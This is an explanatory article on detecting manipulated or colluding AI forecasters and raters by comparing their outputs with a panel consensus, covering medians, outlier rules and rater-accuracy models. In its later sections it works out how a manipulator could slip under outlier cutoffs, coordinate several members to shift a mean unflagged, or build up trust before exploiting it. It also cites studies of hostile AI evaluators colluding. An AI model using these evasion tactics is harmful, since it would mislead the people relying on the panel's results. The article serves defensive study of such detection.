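# Detecting manipulated or colluding AI outputs by comparing them with their peers

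## What does it mean for an AI output to stand apart from its peers?

Peer comparison is a way to check an AI system's answer when nobody yet knows the right one. A tester puts the same question to several AI models, forecasters or raters, computes one value for the group, and looks closely at any answer far from it. Such an answer may mean that someone has tampered with the system, but it may also mean that the system broke down, had information the others lacked, or drew an unlucky sample. Investigators compared banks' interest-rate submissions this way well before anyone tried it on language models.

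Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a small example. Alexander wanted to know whether a new philanthropic project against respiratory infections would work, so he asked how likely it was that the US rate of colds would halve by 2040. He first asked FutureSearch, a company whose AI forecaster is a general-purpose model inside a program that leads it through a long research process. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, and came out at 7%. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster (a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question's ambiguous wording.

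Alexander found this match reassuring. It makes it less likely that either system had gone badly wrong by itself, but it does little to show that 7% is correct, since all three could share a mistake. Alexander doesn't always accept the systems' agreement. When he asked the same two about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, they gave 1% and 2.2%, and he decided that the question lay outside what they were good at.

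### When the truth comes late or never

Alexander writes that, ideally, one would wait until 2040 and see. Even shorter-range questions require some waiting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the institute's public test of AI forecasters against real events, where a new system needs about ten days to reach a provisional leaderboard and 50 to reach the main one. Anyone relying on a manipulated forecast would already have acted on it by then. Human experts can't easily stand in for the truth either. The institute now finds several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though it last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and has extrapolated since. If that finding holds, superforecasters' predictions are more forecasts to compare with the rest, and can no longer be treated as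 the correct answers.

Companies often have one language model grade another's answers for helpfulness or toxicity, then check the grader against a single "correct" human rating for each item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that many items have no such rating. Reasonable people disagree about whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one, and whether a remark is toxic can depend on the culture in which someone makes it.

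When the correct answer is unknown, answers can still be compared with each other. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) propose asking a model whether two responses draw on the same source, instead of asking which is better. They rely on a result from information theory, the data processing inequality, which implies that an agent that distorts its own answer, using only what it already had, cannot increase the information that answer shares with anyone else's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies a related idea, giving an answer points for making a peer's answer easier to predict. In Robertson and Koyejo's tests, their measures distinguished pairs of faithful responses from pairs with one problematic response with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparison therefore provides some evidence of a problem, but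 well short of proof.

### A panel of nine

Alexander also gives a reason to worry about the forecasts that do not match. He writes that a technology company might build a biased AI, or a government might enforce bias on some AIs for political reasons, leading different countries' systems to give different forecasts.

Take an invented case. Nine AI systems forecast the same event and give 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 14, 15 and 40%. The nine form a *panel*, and for any one member the other eight are its *peers*. The *consensus* is the single value that the tester computes from the panel's answers, for instance their median, here 12%. The *gap* is the difference between one member's answer and the consensus on the same question: 28 percentage points for the member at 40%. An *outlier rule* is a stated threshold for the gap, and a *flag* marks an answer or a member that crosses it. A flag is a reason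 to check further and says nothing yet about guilt. (Which thresholds make sense, and how to compute the consensus in the first place, takes some mathematics.)

*Manipulation* means that the member, or someone who controls it, has deliberately changed the answer from the member's best judgement to move a result. It is one of five possible reasons a forecaster answered 40%.

The most mundane reason an output differs from its peers is random noise. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different numbers. The amount of variation depends heavily on the task. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for the same forecast three times for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance was between survey responses, leaving about 4% for chance differences between repeated forecasts. Ratings can vary much more. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses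 via Latent Information* (2025) reports a test in which AI judges scored the same response ten times, and at least one score in five differed from the judge's own most frequent score. A tester needs to know how much a system's answers vary when a prompt is repeated to interpret how much they differ from other systems' answers.

A technical fault can look more suspicious than random noise because it persists. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how a routing error sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Users who landed on a wrong server tended to stay there, so some people saw consistently poor answers while others saw nothing unusual. A separate misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The company says that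 it never lowers quality on purpose, and that it could not at first tell the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. It had similar trouble in spring 2026, when, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug in its coding tool kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. An outsider who sees only a gap between one output and its peers will find such faults even harder to recognise than the people who run the system do.

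An output may also differ from its peers because its source had different information. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts of political events from three AI systems alongside those of experts and the forecasting site Metaculus. Mantic, one of the AI systems, produced its forecasts on June 16, and FutureSearch produced its own between July 7 and 27. The expert survey closed on July 27, and the Metaculus figures date from August 11. A gap between Mantic and the experts could therefore result from up to six weeks of news that Mantic did not have. An outlier in such a comparison might be based on outdated information, or it might be the only forecast that reflects recent news. Bright Line Watch prints the dates next to the forecasts, which is the minimum needed for this kind of comparison.

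An output can also differ from its peers because of a legitimate difference of view. The superforecaster's range of 5 to 10%, for example, reflected two readings of one question. Guerdan and colleagues' model of human ratings separates real differences of interpretation from lapses of attention. Legitimate differences are harder to identify in politics. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports clear political bias in an experiment where four models (GPT-4o mini, Qwen, Llama and GigaChat) judged historical events, each presented with two countries' rival viewpoints. Alexander notes that a slant can enter through the training data even when everyone is trying to avoid it. The same slant would be manipulation if it were put there on instruction to move a result, but the answers could be identical in both cases.

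*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reports an unusually clean experiment on manipulation. It studies forecasters that search the news before answering, and an attacker who can only publish a false but plausible article. The attacker never touches the model but controls what it reads about the question, so this counts as manipulation even though the forecaster has no part in the deceit. When given the article, the forecaster switched to the attacker's side in about three quarters of the prediction-market cases where it had originally opposed the attacker.

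### What a gap is worth as evidence

A gap is evidence of manipulation only so far as manipulation makes that gap more likely than the innocent causes do. In symbols, with *M* for manipulation and *G* for the gap:

odds of *M* after seeing *G* = odds of *M* before × P(*G* | *M*) / P(*G* | not *M*)

The gap affects the tester's conclusion only through the fraction at the end. Its denominator combines noise, faults, information and honest disagreement, each weighted by how common it is. If honest systems produce a gap like this one as often as manipulated systems do, the fraction equals one and the gap is not evidence either way, however odd it looks.

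Zhang and Stadie found that a fabricated article moved forecasts on prediction-market questions across the 50% line in 51.6% of cases, while a genuine article in the same position did so in 17.4%. When the systems did their own searches and never found the false article, the figure was 6.9%. A forecast is about three times as likely to change sides under a fabrication as under real news, and about seven and a half times as likely as under noise. A change of sides is therefore much better evidence of manipulation when fresh news can be ruled out. These ratios are only a guide for panels, because the 6.9% comes from a different set-up and all three figures compare a forecaster with its own earlier answer instead of with its peers.

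For the same reason, a small gap between an output and its peers doesn't show that the output is honest. A manipulator who raises one forecast from 12% to 15% moves it to a value that an honest member of the panel has already given.

Courts have faced the opposite error, treating an extreme pattern as proof. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, describes the case of Jane Bolding, an American nurse tried for murder in 1988. She had been the primary nurse on duty at 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in a comparable period. An epidemiologist testified that the odds of this happening by chance were about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because he found that the statistics showed only that she was present, which was not enough to convict her.

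The figure "one in 100 trillion" is an estimate of how often luck alone would produce such a cluster, not the probability that she was innocent. Luck was not the only innocent explanation, since something that nobody measured might have changed at the hospital. Murder was improbable too. Green and colleagues put proven murders by healthcare staff at perhaps a dozen a year, among many millions of professionals worldwide. They also observe that rare events turn up constantly if one watches enough people. A California couple once won two lotteries in a day, at estimated odds of one in 26 trillion, and nobody seriously claimed that this proved the lotteries were rigged. A tester who monitors thousands of AI outputs should likewise expect some startling gaps from systems that nobody has touched.

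### One manipulator or several

So far only one member has been manipulated, which is the case where measuring a gap works best. *Collusion* is coordination between two or more members to move a result, or to favour one another against the rules, and it can make the honest members stand apart instead. If five of the nine forecasters had agreed to answer 40%, the median would be 40%, and the four honest forecasters would differ from it. Collusion can also defeat the information-theoretic guarantee. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that the guarantee covers an agent that distorts its own answer, but can fail when agents make their answers overlap in ways that help nobody.

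Panel members can move together without coordinating. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions, and the rebuilt systems found the planted article in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% for a simple forecaster that searches once. An attacker could therefore manipulate a whole panel of such thorough searchers without any collusion among them, and comparing the members with each other might reveal very little.

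### Counting flags

Suppose a tester applies an outlier rule to 100 forecasts, and an investigation later establishes which were manipulated. The numbers are again invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of all forecasts that are manipulated (10 in 100, or 10%). The *detection rate* is the share of manipulated forecasts that the rule flags (8 in 10, or 80%). The *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest forecasts that the rule flags (9 in 90, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of flagged forecasts that are manipulated (8 in 17, or 47%).

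People regularly confuse the last two. More than half of the flagged forecasts here are honest, even though a false-alarm rate of 10% sounds as though nine flags in ten must be right. The equation above gives the same result. The odds of manipulation start at 10 to 90, and a flag is eight times as likely for a manipulated forecast as for an honest one, so the odds after a flag are 8 to 9. With a lower base rate, a larger share of the same rule's flags would be wrong.

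Real detection figures can be much worse than these. When Zhang and Stadie gave four language models news passages one at a time and asked whether each was fabricated, the models flagged 97.9% of the fabricated passages but also 45.7% of the genuine ones. If one in five passages were fabricated, precision would be about 35%. The models did far better when they could compare five passages and were told that exactly one was false, picking the right one 94% of the time. Someone testing a real panel doesn't know how many answers were manipulated, and has to allow for several or none.

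## How is the consensus computed, and how far from it is too far?

The nine forecasts in the invented panel were 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 14, 15 and 40%. Whether to flag the 40% depends on how to combine the nine numbers into one and how large a gap to tolerate. A tester should make both choices before seeing any answers. Statisticians worked out most of the options decades ago, but some of the most familiar ones work badly on a panel this small, and the best-known outlier rule cannot flag anything.

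### From nine answers to one

The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by their number, here 131/9, or 14.6%. It is higher than seven of the nine forecasts because the 40% forecast alone adds 4.4 points. The *median* is the middle answer in sorted order, or the average of the middle two if the number of answers is even. Here it is the fifth answer, 12%, and it would still be 12% if the highest forecast were 99%.

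A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed number of answers at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one answer at each end, the 8% and the 40%, gives the panel a mean of 83/7, or 11.9%. The trimming happens on every question, whether or not the dropped answers look wrong, so it usually discards good ones. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a handbook for quality-control engineers, compare this loss to an insurance premium. They suggest trimming about 15% at each end. For a panel of nine, their rounding rule makes that two answers at each end, which gives a mean of 11.8% here. LIBOR, the benchmark interest rate that several banks manipulated, was a trimmed mean of the banks' submissions.

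The *mean of log odds* first puts the forecasts on a different scale. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 12% corresponds to odds of 12 to 88, or 0.136, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that:

log odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The tester averages the log odds and converts the result back into a probability, which for this panel is 13.2%. Log odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 1% to 2% is about as large a step as going from 33% to 50%.

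Forecasters disagree about whether averaging log odds is better than averaging probabilities. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, then 5.5% is the correct probability. But a plain average loses most of what a well-informed forecaster knows about very unlikely events. If one forecaster says 10%, the average is about 5% whether the other says 0.1% or 0.01%.

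For anyone worried about manipulation, it matters more that a bad answer near the middle of the scale shifts the log-odds average less than the plain average, while one near either end shifts it much more. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that forecasts a question five times and records 50% whenever a run crashes. If the other runs come out near 95%, one crash lowers the plain average by about nine points and the log-odds average by only about four. But suppose the ninth member of the panel had answered 0.01% instead of 40%. The plain mean would be 10.1%, and the mean of log odds 5.4%. An answer of exactly 0% would make the log-odds consensus zero whatever the other eight members answered, so a tester who uses this scale has to set a minimum and a maximum first.

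All of these rules count every member equally. A *skill-weighted mean* gives more weight to members with better records:

weighted mean = (*w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here *p* is a member's answer and *w* its weight. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, learned weights of this kind from past questions for 70 AI forecasters on ForecastBench. Their weights don't have to add up to one, so they can also correct the overall scale of a combined forecast. In 11 of 16 comparison groups, they found a weighted pair of weaker forecasters that matched the strongest one available. Adding more models did not consistently help.

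A manipulator could also exploit weights earned in the past. If the member at 40% had three times the weight of each of the others, the weighted mean would be 19.2%. The manipulator could have a member answer honestly for months to build up that weight, then use it on the one question that mattered.

Labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic" have no mean, so the consensus is usually a majority vote. When not everyone answers every question, this can still give some members more say than others. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) found this problem among paid online workers in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*. In two of their four real datasets, some of the people who answered many of the yes-or-no tasks were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Ueda and colleagues divide each vote by the estimated probability that the worker would answer that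 item, so each answer from a prolific worker counts for less. In their simulations, this helped when the busiest workers were the least accurate and hurt when they were the most accurate. Telling which case applies normally requires knowing the right answers.

### How much tampering a consensus can absorb

The *breakdown point* is the share of corrupted answers beyond which someone can move the consensus without limit. For the mean it is zero, since one absurd answer is enough. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give the example of five measurements of a length, all close to 6.3. If someone misplaces a decimal point and records 6.31 as 63.1, the mean jumps from 6.29 to 17.65, while the median stays at 6.28.

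To move the median without limit, a manipulator must corrupt a majority of the answers, or at least five in a panel of nine. A trimmed mean tolerates as many corrupted answers as it trims from one end, because they might all lie on the same side.

| Consensus | Value on the panel | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.6% | 0 |
| Mean of log odds | 13.2% | 0 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 11.9% | 1 in 9 |
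| Mean without the two highest and two lowest | 11.8% | 2 in 9 |
| Median | 12% | 4 in 9 |

The mean's breakdown point of zero slightly overstates its weakness when the answers are percentages. A member whose honest forecast is 12% can raise the mean of nine forecasts by at most 9.8 points, by answering 100%. The median is also less safe than its breakdown point of 4 in 9 suggests. If four members all answer 100%, the median becomes the highest of the five honest forecasts, which may be well above the middle one. A breakdown point measures how many manipulated answers a consensus can tolerate before it becomes worthless, but a smaller shift may be enough for a manipulator.

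The median also has a drawback in theory. Rousseeuw and Hubert note that it varies more from sample to sample than the mean does when the data follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and contain no outliers. For AI forecasts this drawback seems to be tiny. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, compares three ways of combining ten forecasts per question. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), so lower is better. The mean scored 0.1140, the mean without the highest and lowest forecasts 0.1142, and the median 0.1138. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), taking the median of five forecasts from one model improved its Brier score from 0.1665 for a single forecast to 0.1627.

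The median is already common for panels of different models too. Peng and colleagues mention an earlier study that took the median of twelve language models' forecasts and found it about as accurate as a human crowd. The plain mean would be hard to justify on a panel that might contain a manipulator, because it improves accuracy so little.

### Answers with more than one score

An evaluator may score the same answer for its facts, its logic and its relevance, so that each evaluation is a point in a space with several dimensions. The *geometric median* is the point whose distances to all the evaluations have the smallest sum:

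geometric median = the *z* that minimises ‖*z* − *A*₁‖ + … + ‖*z* − *A*ₙ‖

Each *A* is one evaluator's list of scores, and the bars mean straight-line distance. With only one score per answer, the geometric median is the ordinary median. The mean instead minimises the sum of the *squared* distances, so an evaluation twice as far away pulls on it twice as hard. Every evaluation pulls equally hard on the geometric median, whatever its distance, so a dishonest evaluator gains little by exaggerating.

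Computer scientists call a member of a network *Byzantine* if it may behave in any way, because it is broken or because someone hostile controls it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) uses the geometric median to protect a group of language models from such members. In its system, DecentLLMs, "worker" models each answer a question, and "evaluator" models score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, including invented facts and faulty logic. The system takes the geometric median of each answer's evaluations and picks the answer with the highest result. In one example, eight honest evaluators and one hostile one judged ten answers. The hostile evaluator gave full marks to an accomplice's answer and zero to all the others. A correct answer still won with 88.2 out of 100, and the accomplice's got 28.5.

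A plain mean of the scores in that example would have picked the same winner as the geometric median, by 78.9 to 31.2. When Jo and Park added more hostile evaluators, their system withstood six and failed at seven. If the added evaluators scored the answers as the first one did, a plain mean would have withstood five and failed at six, so the geometric median protected against only one more hostile evaluator. The mean did nearly as well because the scores run only from 0 to 100, which limits how far any evaluator can shift it, and because the honest evaluators clearly disliked the accomplice's answer.

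The method failed with seven hostile evaluators even though the eight honest ones were still a majority of the fifteen. The honest evaluators' scores for the winning answer ranged from 66 to 100. Jo and Park acknowledge that wide disagreement among honest evaluators gives hostile ones room to influence the result, and Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, call the method brittle for this reason. Jo and Park also report that DecentLLMs got 71 of 100 exam questions right, against 64 and 50 for two voting schemes, but they assumed which answer each scheme would choose instead of running it.

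Lee and colleagues' method is closer to a trimmed mean that cuts only at the bottom. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers, discards the lowest-scoring ones (up to a fixed number, and only if they score below its own answer), and revises its answer using the rest. It matters that each agent does the scoring itself. An earlier method instead weighted each answer by the confidence its sender claimed. Lee and colleagues tested both methods on four strong agents, two weak but honest ones, and a hostile one that always claimed complete confidence. When every agent could communicate with every other, average accuracy on 30 commonsense questions fell from 69% to 14% under the earlier method and stayed at 69.5% under theirs. They count the weak agents as Byzantine along with the hostile one because the other agents can't tell them apart.

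### Measuring the gap

One could look at the nine forecasts and decide by eye that 40% is too high. Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe a 1976 experiment by Collett and Lewis that tested how well this works. Students saw nine random numbers and a planted outlier, which was always the largest. Sorting the numbers made the students much better at spotting it. They were also more likely to call the largest number an outlier when the data were more spread out. Collett and Lewis thought the students were looking at the difference between the two largest numbers and neglecting the overall spread.

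The *z-score* takes the spread into account:

*z* = (answer − mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, with the sum divided by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. For the panel it is 9.8 points, so the 40% forecast has a z-score of (40 − 14.6)/9.8, or 2.6. A popular rule flags z-scores beyond 3, so the 40% forecast passes. A forecast of 99% in its place would also pass, with a z-score of 2.66.

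No forecast could trigger this rule on a panel of nine. An extreme answer pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, and both effects shrink its z-score. The largest possible z-score among *n* answers is (*n* − 1)/√*n*, which is 2.67 for nine answers. A z-score can exceed 3 only if there are at least eleven answers, and with eleven it can reach only 3.02.

The limit that group size places on z-scores is easy to overlook, even with a great deal of data. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (Chamness and Traylor, 2016) uses data from more than 600,000 hard disks in groups of 14, and the z-scores for how busy each disk was stopped abruptly at 3.474. The team that supplied the data suspected a physical limit, but 13/√14, or 3.474, is the highest z-score possible in any group of 14, whatever is being measured.

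One way to fix the z-score is to lower the cutoff to suit the size of the panel. For a single outlier among nine, Iglewicz and Hoaglin give a critical value of 2.215, which the largest z-score in an honest, normally distributed panel would exceed only 5% of the time. That cutoff flags the 40% forecast. Another way is to compare each forecast only with the others. The other eight forecasts have a mean of 11.4% and a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so 40% is about 12 standard deviations away.

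The *interquartile fence* avoids the mean and standard deviation altogether. The quartiles *Q*₁ and *Q*₃ mark off roughly the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, and the rule flags anything outside

*Q*₁ − 1.5 × (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁) to *Q*₃ + 1.5 × (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁)

Statisticians define quartiles in several slightly different ways. Under Iglewicz and Hoaglin's definition, this panel's quartiles are the third-lowest and third-highest forecasts, 10% and 14%. The fence then runs from 4% to 20%, and the 40% forecast is far outside it.

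The *modified z-score* keeps the form of the z-score but replaces both of its ingredients with ones that a few extreme answers barely change:

modified *z* = 0.6745 × (answer − median) / MAD

MAD is the *median absolute deviation*, the median distance of the answers from their median. The nine forecasts lie 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 2, 3 and 28 points from 12%, and the median of those distances is 2. The factor of 0.6745 puts the result on roughly the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the data are normally distributed. The 40% forecast scores 0.6745 × 28/2, or 9.4, well past the usual cutoff of 3.5.

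If five of the nine members give exactly the same answer, the MAD is zero and the modified z-score of every other answer is infinite. This could easily happen when several models give the same round number, so a tester needs to set a minimum spread in advance.

The cutoff of 3.5 is a convention, and Rousseeuw and Hubert use 2.5 with the same score. On this panel, a cutoff of 2.5 would flag any ninth forecast above 19.4%, and a cutoff of 3.5 any above 22.4%. Stricter rules produce more false alarms. Iglewicz and Hoaglin report that the interquartile fence flags at least one answer in 19.8% of samples of ten honest, normally distributed answers. Replacing the fence's multiplier of 1.5 with 3 lowers this to 2.6%. For the modified z-score, they found by simulation that samples of ten need a cutoff of 3.41 for a 10% rate of false flags and 5.08 for a 2.5% rate.

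The size of the panel also affects how often honest answers are flagged. An honest answer has only a 0.135% chance of being at least three standard deviations above the true average, but the highest of 40 honest answers will be that far out 5.3% of the time, and the highest of 100 will be 12.6% of the time. A cutoff that suits nine forecasters will therefore regularly flag honest ones in a panel of hundreds.

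### Several outliers at once

Now suppose that the members at 14% and 15% also answer 40%, so that the panel's forecasts are 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 40, 40 and 40%. The three wild forecasts are harder to catch than one was, because the mean rises to 20.2%, the standard deviation rises to 14.9 points, and the z-score of a 40% forecast falls from 2.6 to 1.3. Statisticians call it *masking* when outliers make each other look normal in this way.

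Chamness and Traylor derived the general limit. If *k* of *n* answers are equally extreme outliers, none of their z-scores can exceed

√((*n* − 1)(*n* − *k*) / (*nk*))

which for three outliers among nine is 1.33. No sensible cutoff could catch them, since honest panels produce z-scores of that size all the time. By the same formula, a tester who wants five outliers to be able to reach a z-score of 4 needs a panel of at least 86.

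| Rule | One member at 40% | Three members at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| z-score, cutoff 3 | 2.6, no flag | 1.3, no flag |
| z-score, cutoff 2.215 | 2.6, flag | 1.3, no flag |
| Interquartile fence | upper limit 20%, flag | upper limit 85%, no flag |
| Modified z-score, cutoff 3.5 | 9.4, flag | 6.3, flag |

The fence fails too, because the third-highest forecast is now one of the outliers. Rousseeuw and Hubert give the interquartile range a breakdown point of 25%, and three of the nine members, or 33%, are now outliers. The MAD grows only from 2 to 3, so the modified z-score still flags all three. It would also flag four outliers, with a score of 4.7, but not five, which would be a majority.

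Comparing each member only with its peers does not solve the problem either, because the peers of each member at 40% still include the other two. A better way to fix the z-score is to remove outliers one at a time. The generalised ESD test, which the US standards agency NIST describes, removes the answer with the largest z-score, recalculates the mean and standard deviation, and repeats this up to a number of times that the tester has set beforehand. Each step has its own critical value. If a z-score exceeds the critical value for its step, that answer and all those removed before it count as outliers. On the panel with three members at 40%, the largest z-scores are 1.33, then 1.61, then 2.25, against critical values of 2.22, 2.13 and 2.02. Only the third exceeds its critical value, but all three answers therefore count as outliers. With a limit of two removals, the test would have found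 no outliers.

Some tests are prone to the opposite error, *swamping*, in which a real outlier makes a normal answer look suspicious. Iglewicz and Hoaglin demonstrate it with eleven measurements of the strength of gear teeth, of which one, 1958, is clearly too low. A test for exactly two low outliers flags both 1958 and the next-lowest value, 2185, though 2185 is in line with the rest. A tester looking for manipulators would then falsely accuse one AI because of another's behaviour.

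### Percentages or log odds

Every outlier score so far counts a gap of ten percentage points the same anywhere on the scale. In log odds, the panel's median is −1.99, its MAD is 0.205, and the 40% forecast becomes −0.41. The forecast's modified z-score is then 0.6745 × 1.59/0.205, or about 5.2. The rule still flags it, but the score is lower than the 9.4 computed from percentages.

The choice of scale matters much more for forecasts close to 0 or 100%. Suppose the ninth member had answered 1% instead of 40%. The median would then be 11%, and the modified z-score in percentages would be 3.4, just below the threshold for a flag. In log odds, the same forecast scores 7.6, because odds of 1 to 99 are about a twelfth of the odds at 11%. If the tester measured gaps in percentages, someone could manipulate a panel into dismissing a real risk with little chance of being flagged.

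Conversely, a ninth forecast of 25% is flagged in percentages, where it scores 4.4, but not in log odds, where it scores 2.9. A tester who picks the scale after seeing the answers can therefore often decide whether a particular member is flagged.

Whether to measure the distance in percentage points or log odds depends on what the forecasts are for. If the value at stake is proportional to the probability, as it is in a simple bet, the difference between 0.1% and 0.5% is hardly worth investigating, and log odds would exaggerate it. Log odds are better for judging whether the risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, because that difference matters even though it is less than one percentage point.

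Log odds also have a statistical advantage for unlikely events. When the consensus is near zero, forecasts can fall only slightly below it but can rise far above it, so honest ones tend to have a long upper tail. Rousseeuw and Hubert warn that the ordinary interquartile fence, which extends equally far in both directions, flags many regular observations when the data are skewed. Converting to log odds spreads out the low forecasts and compresses the high ones, which often makes the distribution more symmetric.

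### What the rules let through

A manipulator who knows the rule can choose an answer just inside the cutoff. With the modified z-score computed in percentages and a cutoff of 3.5, the ninth member of the panel can answer 22% without being flagged. If its honest forecast was 12%, this raises the mean from 11.44% to 12.56% and leaves the median at 12%. The median can also move. If the honest forecast was 9%, answering 22% raises the median from 11% to 12%. With the score computed in log odds, the same cutoff allows a forecast of 28%.

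A shift of a point or so is small, but several members acting together can cause a larger one. If the members at 14% and 15% join the ninth and all three answer 27%, the MAD rises to 3 and each of them gets a modified z-score of 3.4. The rule flags nobody, yet the mean is now 15.9%, higher than the 14.6% produced by the lone forecast of 40%, which the rule caught easily. The median remains at 12%. Using a median as the consensus therefore limits the damage from manipulation that the outlier rule misses, which is a good reason to use one even when the rule seems to be working.

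Bad answers can also go unnoticed when nobody is trying to hide them. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an example of twenty measurements, four of which are wrong because someone set the instrument incorrectly. One of the four is 17.64, which stands out because all the other values are between 7 and 8, including the other three wrong ones. In another of their examples, the bad data have the same average as the good data but five times the standard deviation, and only about 55% of them fall more than three of the good data's standard deviations from that average. Finding one outlier may lead an investigator to the others if it reveals their common cause. Otherwise, a member that shifts its answers by a few points each time can only be detected across many questions.

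## How can a rater's whole record be tested when the right answers are unknown?

Shifts too small for any outlier rule to flag can become obvious over a long record. Suppose a forecaster has answered 200 questions, its answers average 3 percentage points above the consensus, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points. Random variation partly cancels out in an average, so the average gap is much less noisy than the individual ones:

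standard error of the average gap = 10 / √200 = 0.71 points

The forecaster's average is 4.2 standard errors from zero (3/0.71). If the forecaster had no lean, the average would be that far from zero, in either direction, less than once in 30,000 records. Smaller leans take many more questions to detect, and a lean of 1 point would need 1,800 to produce the same result.

This calculation assumes that the gaps are independent, but they often aren't. If the 200 questions cover 20 topics, and the forecaster's gap is the same on all ten questions within a topic, the tester effectively has only 20 observations. The standard error is then 2.2 points, and the average gap is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. An honest forecaster with an unusual view of inflation could easily produce such a record.

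Even when a rater's lean is certainly not due to luck, it may have an innocent cause, such as caution or a different reading of the scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists the offsets of five AI judges on seven collections of graded items, and 31 of the 35 were negative. A lean that so many judges share probably comes from the way such models grade.

Averaging over a record can also hide selective manipulation. If the forecaster adds 20 points on ten questions and answers the other 190 honestly, its average gap is 1 point, or 1.4 standard errors. A tester who suspected beforehand that someone cared about those ten questions could test them separately, and would find an average gap more than six standard errors from zero. Picking the ten after looking at the record would be unfair, because some group of ten questions will look suspicious in almost any record.

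### Working out who is right from who agrees

When raters give labels instead of numbers, there is no average gap, so testers need another way to judge a record. The most influential is a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates the right answers and each rater's accuracy at the same time, using only the raters' answers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) explains this model and the many later ones based on it.

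This sounds impossible, but a simplified version (the "one-coin" model) shows why it can work. Take three raters who label comments as toxic or not. Each is right with a fixed probability *p*, whatever the comment's true label, and their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which means that

2 × (share of comments on which they agree) − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

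Suppose the first and second raters agree on 74% of comments, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2*p*₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so the first rater is right 90% of the time. The same steps, which use only the agreement rates, give 80% for the second rater and 70% for the third.

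The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make the three accuracies 10, 20 and 30%. Three raters who usually reverse the labels agree with each other exactly as often as three good ones do, so the usual practice is to choose the solution that better matches the majority vote. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) does this when it fits the Dawid–Skene model to the verdicts of AI judges. The method therefore relies on most of the panel being better than chance.

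### The Dawid–Skene model step by step

The full model allows a rater to be good at recognising one label and bad at another. It describes each rater by a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true label. With two labels, two numbers are enough to fill it in. Here are four invented raters:

| Rater | Answers "toxic" when the comment is toxic | Answers "toxic" when it is not |
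|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% |
| Random | 50% | 50% |
| Harsh | 95% | 45% |
| Reversing | 10% | 90% |

If the tester knew these matrices, it would be easy to estimate the true labels. If the tester knew the true labels, it would be easy to count up the matrices. The tester knows neither, so the method alternates between them:

1. Make a first guess at the true labels, for instance by majority vote.
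2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out each rater's confusion matrix, along with the share of comments that are toxic.
3. Use those matrices to calculate a new probability that each comment is toxic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The third step is an application of Bayes' rule. For each possible label, it multiplies the share of comments with that label by the probability of every rater's answer if that label were the true one:

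P(label | answers) ∝ P(label) × P(answer 1 | label) × P(answer 2 | label) × …

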